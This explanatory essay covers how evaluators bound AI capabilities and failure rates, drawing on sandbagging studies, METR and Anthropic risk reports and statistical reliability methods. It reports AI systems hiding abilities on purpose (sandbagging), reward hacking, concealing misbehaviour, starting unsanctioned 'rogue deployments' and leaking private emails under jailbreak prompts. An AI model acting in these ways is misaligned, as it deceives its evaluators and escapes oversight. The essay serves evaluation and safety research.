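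$$\text{average of the } s(e_i) \;\le\; \text{largest of the } s(e_i) \;\le\; C.$$

The best observed rate is therefore a lower bound on $C$, the best rate the model could reach, although it is a higher and more useful bound than the average. Calling it an upper bound could lead the regulator to conclude that the model can do no better, which the test can't show. The term "best observed performance" would avoid this problem.

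A best-case success is also weak evidence of reliability. An agent that publishes one app might fail on the next nine. Kapoor and colleagues recommend that evaluators also report how success depends on spending or the number of attempts, where they can.

### Models trained to hide an ability

In the cases so far, the model was trying to succeed. To test whether evaluators can recover an ability that a model conceals, researchers have trained models to hide one. They know what each model can do, so they can check how much of the hidden ability a given method recovers. These experiments come closest to measuring $q$.

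Greenblatt and colleagues say that a model exhibits a capability if it answers well across a representative set of inputs, and possesses the capability if some reasonable prompt would make it do so. Asking a model to act as a professional translator is reasonable, but giving it a French–English dictionary is not, because the dictionary supplies the skill being tested.

Researchers trained models to perform well only when the prompt contained a secret password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. On programming problems, for example, a model with seven billion parameters (adjustable weights) imitated one with a billion. The researchers then tried to recover the hidden ability without using the password.

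Fine-tuning on a single good answer often recovered most of the hidden performance on tasks that required a long written answer. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred good answers, probably because each one contains so little information. Training on one subject often unlocked others too, even when each subject had its own password.

The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. When Greenblatt and colleagues trained the locked model on answers from a mediocre model, it became better than the model that wrote the answers but often stayed far below its own hidden level, however many examples they used. They point out that this weakens Anthropic's 2024 tests of Claude 3 for dangerous capabilities, in which the company fine-tuned the model on answers from an earlier Claude.

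If evaluators can recognise a good answer but can't write one, they can use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for success. In one version, the model produced 640 solutions, the researchers trained it on the best 64, and they repeated this 50 times. This recovered most of the hidden programming ability. It worked much less well for mathematics, because the locked model imitated a model so weak at it that it rarely produced a correct solution to reward. When the researchers locked a model to produce random text, reinforcement learning recovered nothing.

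*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder test led by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. One team prepared five models, two of them sandbaggers. The other team had to identify the sandbaggers without knowing how many there were or how their opponents had trained them. The three honest models could have distracting habits, such as switching languages while reasoning.

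The evaluators first had 160 person-hours to read the models' answers, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activity, but could not train them. They then had another 80 hours in which they could train the models. To win, they had to assign a sandbagging probability of at least 90% to each sandbagger and at most 50% to each honest model.

| Model | What it really was | Evaluators' probability of sandbagging, before training | After training |
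|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagger on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagger on hacking challenges only | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest, with odd verbal habits | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest, switches languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest, a small model disguised as a larger one | 95% | 95% |

The evaluators judged one of the five models correctly in the first phase and two in the second. Before they could train the models, they declared Cedar the only one fit for deployment. Its wrong answers looked like the honest mistakes of a weaker model because its makers had trained it to imitate one. The evaluators suspected Yew partly because they expected a model of its apparent size to do better. The rules probably encouraged them to exaggerate their confidence, but they made mistakes in both directions.

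Prompting misled the evaluators badly. Some honest models improved more than Cedar did, and apparently irrelevant text, such as Bible verses, could help as much as a serious attempt at elicitation. Probes, which are simple classifiers used to find signs of deception in a model's internal activity, correctly flagged Cedar. But they also reacted to harmless double negatives in other models, and the evaluators didn't trust them enough to act on the result.

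Fine-tuning on one correct demonstration from the test was much more effective. It raised Cedar's scores sharply on several tests, which is why the evaluators changed their minds about Cedar. They ran out of time to try this with Oak on the hacking challenges, and wrongly became less suspicious of it. When Taylor and colleagues tried it after the contest, Oak's score rose by about 35 percentage points.

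The password raised Oak's score by only 13 points, so fine-tuning had done more than undo the sandbagging. Fine-tuning also improved honest models, raising Baobab's score on difficult science questions by 10 points. It is therefore better for measuring what a model can do than for catching a sandbagger. A regulator who wants to know the model's highest score may not mind where the improvement came from, unless the training taught the model how to pass that particular test. In tic-tac-toe, for example, most models reached nearly 100% because their opponent always played the same way and they could win by repeating the moves in the demonstration.

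The task being demonstrated also matters. Training Cedar on one test usually helped it on others, because it was holding back on many of them. Taylor and colleagues found that training on other tests did not bring out the hidden skill in a model like Oak, which hides only one. Greenblatt and colleagues got a similar result when they trained their models on subjects where nothing was hidden. Evaluators therefore need a correct example of the task they are worried about.

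Barnett and Thiergart see fine-tuning as limited by what evaluators can demonstrate. Evaluators can show a model how to exploit a known type of security flaw, but they can't demonstrate an attack that no human has thought of. Reinforcement learning needs no demonstrations, but the model must first succeed a few times by chance, and a model that is deliberately hiding an ability may never do so. Fine-tuning could therefore give evaluators a high $q$ for attacks that people already know how to carry out, but a much lower one for attacks beyond human skill.

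Even the favourable results come from artificial cases. A password-locked model follows a simple rule that its makers gave it, and an ability that a model hides without being given such a rule might be harder to unlock. In a small experiment, Greenblatt and colleagues found that models locked from the start of their training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models locked afterwards. The main contest run by Taylor and colleagues had one team of evaluators and two sandbaggers, both built from the same original model. Taylor and colleagues offer no statistical guarantee, so nobody can turn their results into a value of $q$ for a new model.

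### What OpenAI concedes

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards before release for models that reach a "High" capability threshold, and even during development for models that reach a "Critical" one. The framework aims to measure the "full extent" of a model's capabilities, but describes any one-time elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling", in a sentence quoted in AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. AI Lab Watch agrees that tests give a lower bound, but objects that the point of these evaluations is to find an upper bound.

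The objection is sound, because OpenAI has to believe that a model is below a threshold to release it without that threshold's safeguards, and a lower bound can't support that belief. The framework's answer to sandbagging has the same difficulty. OpenAI would either use elicitation that overcomes the sandbagging or adopt a "conservative upper bound" on how the model would have scored if it had tried. The tests can't supply that bound, so somebody has to argue for it, perhaps by adding a safety margin of the kind that *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) recommends for capability thresholds.

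In July 2026 OpenAI stated that its GPT-5.6 models did not reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. It reported that the two stronger models, Sol and Terra, could find vulnerabilities and pieces of exploits, but in testing had been unable to carry out complete attacks on well-defended targets by themselves. OpenAI's conclusion may well have been correct, but because it was drawn from failed attempts, its strength depends on how likely the testers were to get a complete attack from a model capable of carrying one out.

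A month later OpenAI was evaluating Astra, a more capable, unreleased model. OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" critical cyber capabilities, citing its own test results and the judgement of experts. It could say this without having seen Astra complete a critical attack, as long as it no longer had a convincing argument that Astra couldn't.

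## How evaluators argue for an upper estimate without a proof

An evaluator who can't prove an upper limit on a model's abilities can still give reasons to believe in one. METR did this in unusual detail in its November 2025 report on OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It examined whether OpenAI's models could become capable enough within the next six months to cause a catastrophe, and it concentrated on two dangers. The first was that AI systems might make AI researchers more than ten times as productive, which could speed up progress dangerously. The second was that AI systems might acquire computing resources and keep running on them independently of people, which METR calls rogue replication.

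METR measured the model's 50% time horizon, projected how far OpenAI's models might improve by April 2026, and argued that a model at that level would still be too weak to pose either danger.

### The starting estimate

METR estimated the model's time horizon at 162 minutes, with a 95% interval from 75 to 350 minutes. If that estimate was too low, the projection would also be too low, so METR looked for ways it might have underestimated the model.

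METR's estimate depended partly on how it treated reward hacks, which are runs that pass by exploiting a flaw in the test. A monitor built on GPT-5 flagged 27 of 385 runs as possible reward hacks. METR's staff reviewed them, confirmed 14 and counted those as failures. Counting them as successes would have given a horizon of about 3 hours 50 minutes. METR also found seven faulty tasks, some of which required tools the model didn't have. Dropping those tasks while still counting the reward hacks as failures gave 3 hours 28 minutes. Making both changes gave about 5 hours 15 minutes, with an interval from 2 to 17.4 hours.

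That last estimate is deliberately generous. METR considers the 14 runs unambiguous cheating, and it looked for faulty tasks only among the model's failures, so removing those tasks was likely to raise the score. Removing them also raised GPT-5's horizon by about 28%, the same increase as for the newer model.

METR also checked its elicitation. It allowed the model 32 million tokens (word fragments) per attempt, its largest budget so far, and saw only modest gains beyond 5 million. Two other scaffolds, including OpenAI's Codex, seemed to do worse than METR's, though METR could not run them on exactly the same tasks.

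METR looked for sandbagging in 81 transcripts that included the model's reasoning and found no sign that the model had considered underperforming. The GPT-5 monitor that helped with this search had caught 79% of artificial examples of sandbagging in an earlier test. This figure is useful because it estimates how often the search would detect sandbagging if it were present. But it applies only to models that write down their intention to sandbag, and METR concedes that it might have found no direct evidence even if the model had been sandbagging.

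### Projecting six months ahead

METR projected the horizon with a bootstrap. Each resample of the data produced a horizon $h$ for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and a doubling time $d$ for OpenAI's models. The projected horizon $t$ days after the model's release was then

$$H(t) = h \cdot 2^{(t+60)/d}.$$

The extra 60 days allow for the possibility that OpenAI had an equally capable undisclosed model in internal use two months before the release, in which case its best internal model would already be two months ahead. For each future date, METR took the 97.5th percentile of the projections, which only 2.5% of the resamples exceeded. For April 2026 this was 13 hours 25 minutes.

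A rough calculation shows where that number comes from. It projects the central estimate of 2 hours 42 minutes forward to mid-April, about 150 days after the release. The result is about 5.3 hours if horizons double every seven months, and just under 9 hours if they double every four. METR's figure is higher than both because the 97.5th percentile also allows for the test having underestimated the current model. The 60 days alone raise the projection by about 22% at the slower rate and 41% at the faster one.

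METR then used its judgement, rather than a calculation, to raise the ceiling to 20 hours, because it believed that most reasonable ways of doing the projection would give a lower figure. The new ceiling is 7.4 times the measured horizon, but it depends on METR having been right to count the reward hacks as failures and keep the faulty tasks. The generous rescoring nearly doubled the starting estimate, and doubling the projection in the same way would put it at about 26 hours. The interval for the rescored estimate also reached 17.4 hours for a model that already existed, which is more than METR projected for April.

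The 97.5th percentile describes the projections that METR's method produces if the historical trend continues, so it does not mean there is a 97.5% chance that the ceiling would hold. METR says it cannot rule out a break in the trend from an algorithmic breakthrough or an especially large increase in computing power, and makes its conclusion conditional on no such break. If a regulator thinks there is a 10% chance of a break within six months, the projection can justify only about 88% confidence in the 13-hour figure (90% of 97.5%), even if the rest of the argument is correct.

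### From a time horizon to a danger

The ceiling is reassuring only if a model below it is too weak to cause harm in either of the two ways. METR first explains that such a model would probably fail more than half the time at tasks that take a skilled programmer over 20 hours, such as rebuilding a Flash video game by playing it. Its 80% horizon would be about a quarter of its 50% horizon, so it would fail more than a fifth of the time at many day-long tasks.

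METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and an earlier version of it on two tasks of more than 20 hours: writing a program that tells people when and where to stargaze, and building a text adventure game. All five attempts at each task failed. Five straight failures are weaker evidence than they look, because a model that succeeds 45% of the time would fail five times in a row about once in twenty.

METR's argument about the tenfold speed-up is based on the time people spend checking the AI's work. If checking and correcting the AI's code takes a fraction $r$ of the time it would take to write it by hand, the work can't go more than $1/r$ times faster. METR thinks $r$ is probably above 10% in at least some areas, which would keep the speed-up there below ten. A larger speed-up would require an AI reliable enough to work with very little checking. In a trial METR also ran in early 2025, experienced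 open-source developers gained little or nothing from using AI, even on short tasks, although the models of the time had horizons of about an hour.

Rogue replication would require a model to carry out complex operations while avoiding fraud-prevention teams and the police. In METR's experience, AI agents do worse in such messy settings than on benchmarks. Agents that could solve many hour-long programming problems made catastrophic mistakes when they had to stock a vending machine.

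These reasons are sensible but much less precise than the projection they support. METR doesn't give a horizon at which either danger would begin, so a reader can't tell how far above 20 hours that would be. The argument about checking also depends on people continuing to check. A company in a hurry might check less and accept more mistakes.

### What METR took on trust

OpenAI knew far more about the model than METR could learn in a two-week evaluation. METR therefore sent the company a list of questions and used the answers as assumptions, without independently verifying any of them.

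| What METR assumed | What OpenAI told METR |
|---|---|
| Training had not made the test results misleading | The model's relevant capabilities had not been artificially suppressed, and OpenAI had not directly trained it to hide misaligned reasoning |
| The model was not much better than earlier ones at sandbagging or tampering | Its measured capabilities fitted the trend in training compute, and OpenAI had no particular reason to think its reasoning was harder to monitor than METR would assume |
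| OpenAI's own evidence agreed with METR's | OpenAI knew of nothing that directly contradicted the main results, and had shared any technique known to improve performance drastically |
| The model had no unexpectedly easy way to sabotage evidence, safety or security | OpenAI did not rely on it for critical safety work and kept some human oversight of its security-critical actions |
| The assumptions behind the 20-hour ceiling were reasonable | Confidential information |

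The assurance about techniques helps with the elicitation problem because it means METR wasn't missing a powerful method that OpenAI already had, though it can't cover methods that nobody had discovered yet. The confidential information is harder for an outsider to weigh. METR chose the 60-day allowance before OpenAI told it anything about the subject, and says that what it learned later made it more confident in the ceiling. Readers have to take METR's word for that. METR in turn relied on OpenAI's assurances, and the bootstrap would not show if one of them was false.

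OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's report before METR could publish it. METR understood that they were checking for confidential material, and says it did not change any conclusions because of the review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that relied on non-public information, and METR advises the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

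METR had more freedom in its later *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models and had no right to approve the public report. They could still redact their own non-public information, or withdraw partway through without METR disclosing it. METR also admits that it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and that its need for good relationships with the companies affected its decisions. Such filtering could make an upper estimate too low, because it is most likely to remove evidence that would raise the estimate.

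### How the ceiling held up

METR's earlier report on GPT-5 made a claim that was almost impossible to test. It found that "incremental" development beyond GPT-5 was unlikely to be dangerous, and defined incremental partly as an improvement no bigger than the one from OpenAI's o3 to GPT-5. A bigger improvement would therefore have fallen outside the claim rather than disproved it. METR recognised this circularity and defined the new ceiling over a six-month period, so that later measurements could show it to be wrong.

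METR's later measurements of OpenAI's models came from the enlarged task suite of January 2026:

| OpenAI model | Release | 50% horizon on the enlarged suite |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | 3 h 57 min |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 6 h 34 min |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | February 2026 | 6 h 30 min |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 5 h 42 min |

The highest of these is about half the 13 hours 25 minutes that METR had projected. The change of suite makes this comparison less favourable to METR than it should be, because GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 46% higher on the new tasks. Dividing GPT-5.2's horizon by 1.46 gives about 4.5 hours on the old scale, though this conversion is rough because the change may not have affected every model equally. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) also describes the growth trend as somewhat sensitive to the choice of tasks, so a projection from the new suite would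 have produced a different ceiling.

The result also depends on the scoring rule. An AI-generated news item credited to Smith puts GPT-5.4 at about 13 hours if reward hacks count as successes. That is just below the projection, but it would be about 9 hours on the old scale.

So the ceiling held for every OpenAI model that METR measured in the period. But METR says it has no horizon for GPT-5.5, and the public figures don't cover whatever OpenAI was using internally, which the ceiling was meant to include. GPT-5.6 Sol, whose horizon depends almost entirely on how METR scores cheating, came out in June, after the period ended.

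Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours on the new suite, which is above the projection's 13 hours 25 minutes. This doesn't count against the projection, because METR based it on the growth rate of OpenAI's models and applied it only to OpenAI. A regulator worried about the whole industry could therefore learn little from it.

One success is also weak evidence that the method works. A ceiling at the 97.5th percentile should hold almost every time, but a much less reliable ceiling would also pass most single checks. And METR could hardly have measured a 20-hour horizon if a model had reached one. To find the limits of its old suite, METR imagined an agent that matched the best result any model had achieved on each task. This composite had a horizon of about 10 hours, or 15 hours 35 minutes without the faulty tasks.

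METR's conclusion about rogue replication is harder to check than the number. In the *Frontier Risk Report*, METR judged that the internal agents of February and March 2026 could plausibly start small "rogue deployments", meaning groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but lacked the means to make them highly robust against security measures. This is consistent with the November conclusion that OpenAI's agents would be unlikely to acquire, maintain and defend their own resources. METR expected the robustness of rogue deployments to increase substantially within months, so neither conclusion would stay valid for long.

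### Tests that can rule a capability out

A company deciding whether a model has crossed a danger threshold often needs to know only that the model is below it, not exactly how capable the model is. One approach is to test the model on a task that any dangerous model could do and see whether it fails.

Suppose the regulator wants to rule out that a model can break into the hospital's network. Evaluators could give the model an outdated copy of the pharmacy software with well-known flaws and switch off the defences. Any model that could break into the real network should be able to break into this copy easily. If the model fails even after evaluators have tried hard to elicit its best performance, the regulator has good reason to think it couldn't manage the real attack.

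If the model passes, however, the regulator learns very little about the real attack, because the model may be able to break into an undefended copy of a hospital's systems but not into a defended hospital. A pass removes the reason to think the model is safe without giving a reason to think it is dangerous. The evaluators then need a harder test, which costs more and takes longer to build.

Failure on an easy task gives stronger reassurance that a model is not dangerous, but improving models soon pass such tasks. Harder tasks remain useful for longer, but a model could fail one for an incidental reason and still be dangerous by another route.

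Using an easier task is a form of safety margin, because the company acts before the model reaches the dangerous level. If the dangerous level is a number, the company can calculate the margin. Suppose the regulator decides that a 50-hour horizon on hacking tasks would be dangerous. The measured horizon might be too low by a factor of 2. Attackers might later find better elicitation that raises the horizon by another factor of 1.5. If the company tests its models every six months while horizons double every four months, its newest model's horizon could grow by a factor of about 2.8 between tests. Multiplied together, these factors come to about 8.5, so the company would have to act when it measured a horizon of about 6 hours.

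Multiplying the factors is cautious, since it assumes that everything goes wrong at once. The 50-hour figure is a bigger problem. I made it up for the example, and nobody has shown at what horizon a model becomes dangerous. Without that number, a company can't say how large its margin is.

### Anthropic's survey of 16 employees

Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report argued that there was very little risk of its model Claude Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. Its reasoning went roughly as follows:

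1. Opus 4.6 can't easily replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic.
2. It therefore can't fully automate AI research.
3. AI research serves as an early warning for other fields, so the model probably can't automate those either.
4. The risk of a catastrophe from automated research is therefore very low.

Using an entry-level researcher as the threshold leaves a safety margin, because automating one junior job should be easier than automating a whole field. But Anthropic could no longer use tests to support the claim that Opus 4.6 couldn't do the junior job, because the model had saturated most of its tests of autonomy. It relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees instead.

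METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the report's conclusion but finds the evidence inadequate. Anthropic's survey asked 16 employees whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools and scaffolding. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely", defined as less than 50%. If all 16 had believed the chance was 40%, they would all have chosen it, and the result would have looked unanimously reassuring.

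Five of the 16 employees initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them to clarify their answers, and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR saw only summaries of these conversations, and found no sign of strong pressure. But Anthropic did not follow up in the same way with employees whose answers implied low risk, so it could correct only answers that were too high.

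Anthropic then summarised the survey as showing that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. In its review of the original version, METR objected that this counted a missing answer as a no, because one of the five participants had never directly answered the question, although Anthropic thought that person had clearly been answering a different question. METR expected Anthropic to correct the summary.

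The wording may also have influenced the answers. The introduction described the survey as one of Anthropic's main inputs for ruling the threshold in or out, and the crucial question came under a heading about capabilities "that we don't expect to see" within three months. Based on its own trials with software developers, METR also doubts that employees can accurately judge how a model affects their work. It is especially sceptical that they can judge what the best possible elicitation could achieve with a model they haven't used for long.

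Better survey answers would not have fixed the later steps of Anthropic's argument. METR thinks AI research is likely to be a good early warning for other fields, but says Anthropic should have argued for this, perhaps by comparing how models and experts perform in each field. METR also points out that AI could speed up research dramatically without automating all of it. If models did all the programming, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people only chose the direction, progress could become dangerously fast even though Anthropic's claim about full automation was still true. The safety margin is therefore smaller than the reference to entry-level researchers suggests.

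METR says it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the original Risk Report. It was persuaded by its own evaluations and by months of public use of Opus 4.6 without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field. That is good evidence about Opus 4.6, but most of those months came after Anthropic had released the model. A company can't justify releasing a model by citing the uneventful months that followed, and a model used only internally would have no public record.

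METR recommends a larger survey with neutral wording and an option for very low probabilities, such as less than 1%. It also suggests tracking earlier signs of acceleration, such as gains in algorithmic efficiency. Anthropic could have vetoed METR's review but let it appear without redactions. External review did not become routine, however. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August 2026 edition, thezvi (2026) notes that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust had the authority to request an external review but had not done so.

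METR (2026) also relied on indirect evidence when it judged that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. It argued that Sol was not far ahead of existing models, which is a reasonable argument against a sudden leap. This gives less reassurance about gradual progress, because a model only slightly better than the last could still cross the threshold.

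METR was also somewhat reassured that OpenAI had noticed Sol cheating and concealing misbehaviour. It inferred that the company would probably notice more dangerous tendencies too. But the detected cases don't show how many went undetected. METR recognises a related problem, that a future model that appears to misbehave less may have learned to hide it better.

### When nobody can rule the capability out

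When evaluators have neither seen a dangerous capability nor found a convincing argument that it is absent, the company can apply safeguards as if the model had the capability. Anthropic did this in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections against helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that the model had crossed the threshold for those protections, but could no longer clearly rule it out. OpenAI faced the same kind of uncertainty about Astra's cyber capabilities in August 2026.

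A simple calculation shows why a company might take precautions against something it thinks is unlikely. Let $c$ be the cost of the safeguards, $L$ the loss they would prevent if the model is dangerous, and $p$ the probability that it is. The safeguards are worth having when

$$p > \frac{c}{L}.$$

If the loss would be 100 times the cost of the safeguards, the company should apply them whenever the probability is above 1%. To justify leaving them out, it would need evidence that the probability is below 1%. A survey whose lowest option is "less than 50%" can't provide that evidence, however many employees choose that option.

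But a company that treats every uncertain case as dangerous may keep a harmless model from people who would benefit from it, including the hospital that wants its software repaired. Uncertain cases will become more common as models pass more of the easy tests, and the company will have to either apply the safeguards more often or pay for harder tests.

A precautionary classification means only that the company could not defend an upper estimate below the threshold, so it does not establish the threshold as a lower bound on the model's capability.

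## Bounds from random sampling of a model's outputs

An argued ceiling has no known error rate. When the question is about an average, such as how often the hospital's model gets a repair wrong, evaluators can calculate a bound that has a known chance of being wrong. They test the model on a random sample of the kind of repairs the hospital needs, count the failures and calculate the bound from that count.

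### The exact binomial bound

If a model's true failure rate is $p$ and the trials are independent, the chance that it completes $n$ randomly drawn repairs without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. For a model that fails 1% of the time, the chance of completing 1,000 repairs without a failure is about 1 in 23,000, so such a result is strong evidence against a 1% failure rate.

The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean run has exactly a 5% chance:

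$$(1-p_U)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p_U = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

For 1,000 trials with no failures, this is about 0.3%. The bound is roughly $3/n$ because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. The earlier figure of three failures per million miles comes from the same approximation.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed at 95% confidence | At 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | About 300 | About 460 |
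| 0.1% | About 3,000 | About 4,600 |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 30,000 | About 46,000 |
| 1 in a million | About 3 million | About 4.6 million |

At a 5% failure rate and 95% confidence the formula gives 59 trials, a number that nuclear safety analysts use as a rule.

If the model fails $k$ times, the bound is the failure rate at which $k$ or fewer failures would have a 5% chance:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{n}{i}\, p_U^{\,i}\,(1-p_U)^{n-i} = 0.05.$$

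This is the Clopper–Pearson bound, published in 1934. One failure in 1,000 trials raises the upper bound on the failure rate from 0.3% to 0.47%, and two raise it to 0.63%. For the model that repaired 174 flaws out of 200, the formula gives a lower bound of about 82% on the success rate. For the model that repaired 20 out of 20, where the usual standard error was zero, it gives 86%.

These are one-sided bounds. A two-sided 95% interval allows a 2.5% chance of error in each direction, which raises the upper bound after 1,000 clean trials to 0.37%.

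### What 95% confidence means

The 95% describes the procedure for calculating the bound. *SAFER* (Wang, Fan and Wang, 2025), which presents a method for controlling errors in question answering, defines it as a probability "over the draw of the calibration set", meaning the random choice of test cases. If many teams each drew their own 1,000 repairs and calculated a bound, at least 95% of them would get a bound no lower than the true failure rate. A bound is too low only when a team sees unusually few failures, and the formula keeps the chance of that to 5% or less.

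This is different from a 95% chance that a particular model's failure rate is below its bound. Imagine that 99 out of every 100 models submitted to the hospital fail 0.4% of the time, and the other one never fails. A model with the 0.4% rate has a 1.8% chance of completing 1,000 repairs without a failure. Because these models are so common, they would make up about 64% of the models that complete all 1,000 without a failure, and the 0.3% bound would be wrong for all of them.

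Choosing among tests after seeing the results also weakens the guarantee. If a developer tests ten versions that each fail 0.3% of the time, there is a 40% chance that at least one will have a clean run of 1,000. The simplest correction is to divide the 5% chance of error by the number of versions, which raises the bound for a clean run to 0.53%. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (Shen, 2026) makes the same correction when choosing among many confidence thresholds. A developer who fixes each failure and then runs the same cases again needs a fresh sample, because the fixes were based on those cases.

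### Why testing cannot establish ultra-high reliability

*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) argues that testing can't show that software fails less than once per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) recall in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that the paper was prompted by this requirement for some safety-critical systems.

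Under the binomial bound, a system would have to run without failure for about three billion hours, or roughly 340,000 years, to support a rate of at most one failure per billion hours at 95% confidence. A thousand copies running in parallel would still need 340 years. If the developer changed the software during that time, the earlier hours would be evidence about a different program.

Butler and Finelli, two NASA researchers, made a similar argument in 1993 and extended it to tests that take account of a program's internal structure. If three separately written programs vote on each output, each fails once in 1,000 hours, and their failures are independent, all three will fail together only once in a billion hours. But the failures may not be independent, since different programmers can make the same mistake on the same hard input. Checking this by testing requires observing how often the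 programs fail together, which takes as long as the original test.

The software may still be reliable enough, but nobody could know that from a practical amount of testing. In *Rigorously Assessing Software Reliability and Safety*, Strigini and Fenton (1996) still considered it impossible to give a sound demonstration of very high dependability before the software went into operation. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics, highly recommends statistical testing for its most demanding category of software. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the standard also acknowledges that ultra-high reliability is difficult to demonstrate this way.

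Language models are easier to test in one respect, because a short answer takes seconds and it is practical to collect three million of them. But at ten minutes each, a person would need 500,000 hours to check three million repairs, so in practice another program has to do it. Language models also need to be more reliable, because people query them billions of times a day (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026, *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*). A failure rate of one in a million would mean a thousand failures for every billion queries.

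### Using prior evidence to shorten the test

The binomial bound does not use what an evaluator knew before the test. A Bayesian calculation does, by starting with a probability for each possible failure rate and updating on the results. An evaluator who starts by treating all failure rates as equally likely gains very little, because after $n$ clean trials, the probability that the next $n$ will also be clean is then only about 50%.

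Stronger prior evidence can shorten the test. Suppose the evaluator is already sure, with probability $\theta$, that the failure rate is no higher than some very low value $\epsilon$, and wants to be confident that it is below a bound $b$. The least favourable beliefs consistent with this put all of $\theta$ exactly at $\epsilon$ and the rest just above $b$. After $n$ clean trials, the evaluator's confidence in the bound is then at least

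$$\frac{\theta(1-\epsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\epsilon)^n+(1-\theta)(1-b)^n}.$$

Let $b$ be one in a million and $\epsilon$ one in ten million. The standard bound requires three million clean trials to reach 95% confidence. An evaluator who starts 90% sure needs only about 830,000, but one who starts 50% sure needs about 3.3 million. One who starts 95% sure needs no trials.

The test can be short only if the evaluator already has good reason to expect a very low failure rate. That reason might come from a proof about part of the system, or from the record of an earlier version if the new version is no worse. For a new language model, it is hard to see what would justify being 90% sure, before testing, that the failure rate is at most one in ten million.

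The evaluator may also doubt that the trials are independent. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) includes this doubt in the calculation. In the worst case, the system's failure rate is too high, but its test results are so strongly correlated that it is still likely to pass every test. An evaluator who can't rule this out should be less confident after a clean run than if the trials were known to be independent.

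### Certifying behaviour over a distribution of prompts

A failure rate is meaningful only for a particular mix of tasks. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) therefore defines reliability as the probability that a model completes its next $n$ tasks without failing, given how likely each task is in practice.

*Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) introduced a programming language for specifying such a mix and testing a model on it. The user builds a graph, for example one that links similar harmful questions. A Lumos program picks a question at random, moves to a linked question and then to another, and puts all three to the model in one conversation. A judge, usually another program, decides whether every answer was safe. Each conversation counts as one trial, and after enough trials Lumos calculates a Clopper–Pearson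 interval.

The calculation requires independent trials from an unchanging distribution. The model and the judge must therefore have no memory of earlier trials and must stay the same throughout the test. A company that updated its model halfway through would invalidate the result.

Chaudhary and colleagues tested two small models that answer questions about images, Llava and Qwen2-VL, on simulated driving scenes. These are the 95% intervals for the share of correct answers:

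| Question | Model | Clear weather | Heavy rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a right turn possible? | Llava | 89–96% | 50–62% |
| Is a right turn possible? | Qwen2-VL | 78–88% | 3–10% |
| Is it necessary to stop? | Llava | 19–30% | 58–71% |
| Is it necessary to stop? | Qwen2-VL | 49–61% | 79–90% |

They give a measured accuracy beside some of the intervals, such as 83.2% for Qwen2-VL on right turns in clear weather. A reader then has both an estimate and a guaranteed minimum of 78%. (They report 200 samples per test, but 83.2% of 200 is 166.4, so one of these figures must be slightly off.)

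What counts as a failure depends on the specification. Chaudhary and colleagues describe Qwen2-VL's answers about right turns in the rain as "incorrect and unsafe" with a probability of at least 90%. But the correct answer in that test was always that the turn was possible, and in the failure they show, the model advised against turning because visibility was poor. That answer is wrong, but it would make a car too cautious. Llava's failures on stopping seem much more dangerous. In one, the model was shown a barrier ahead and answered that the road was clear.

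Lumos can also consider answers that a model could give but that weren't sampled. A language model produces text one token at a time and assigns a probability to each possible next token, so a program can calculate the probability of any complete answer. *BEAVER* (2025) uses these probabilities to prove lower and upper bounds on the probability that a model's answer to a single prompt will satisfy some rule. In its simplest form, it starts with a lower bound of 0 and an upper bound of 1. For each new answer it examines, it adds that answer's probability to the lower bound if the answer satisfies the rule, and subtracts it from the upper bound if not. The true probability always stays between the two bounds.

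Chaudhary and colleagues used BEAVER to test whether models would reveal private email addresses. They combined each request with randomly assembled jailbreak instructions, which are meant to defeat a model's safety training. For each of ten requests, they sampled 50 of these prompts, averaged BEAVER's bounds across them and added a margin for sampling error. For Qwen-3, a model with four billion parameters, the bounds on the probability of revealing the address averaged 24% and 48% over the ten requests. They conclude with 95% confidence that the model has at least a 24% chance of leaking an address. However, that figure is an average from ten intervals that each have 95% confidence, so the confidence in the average could be lower.

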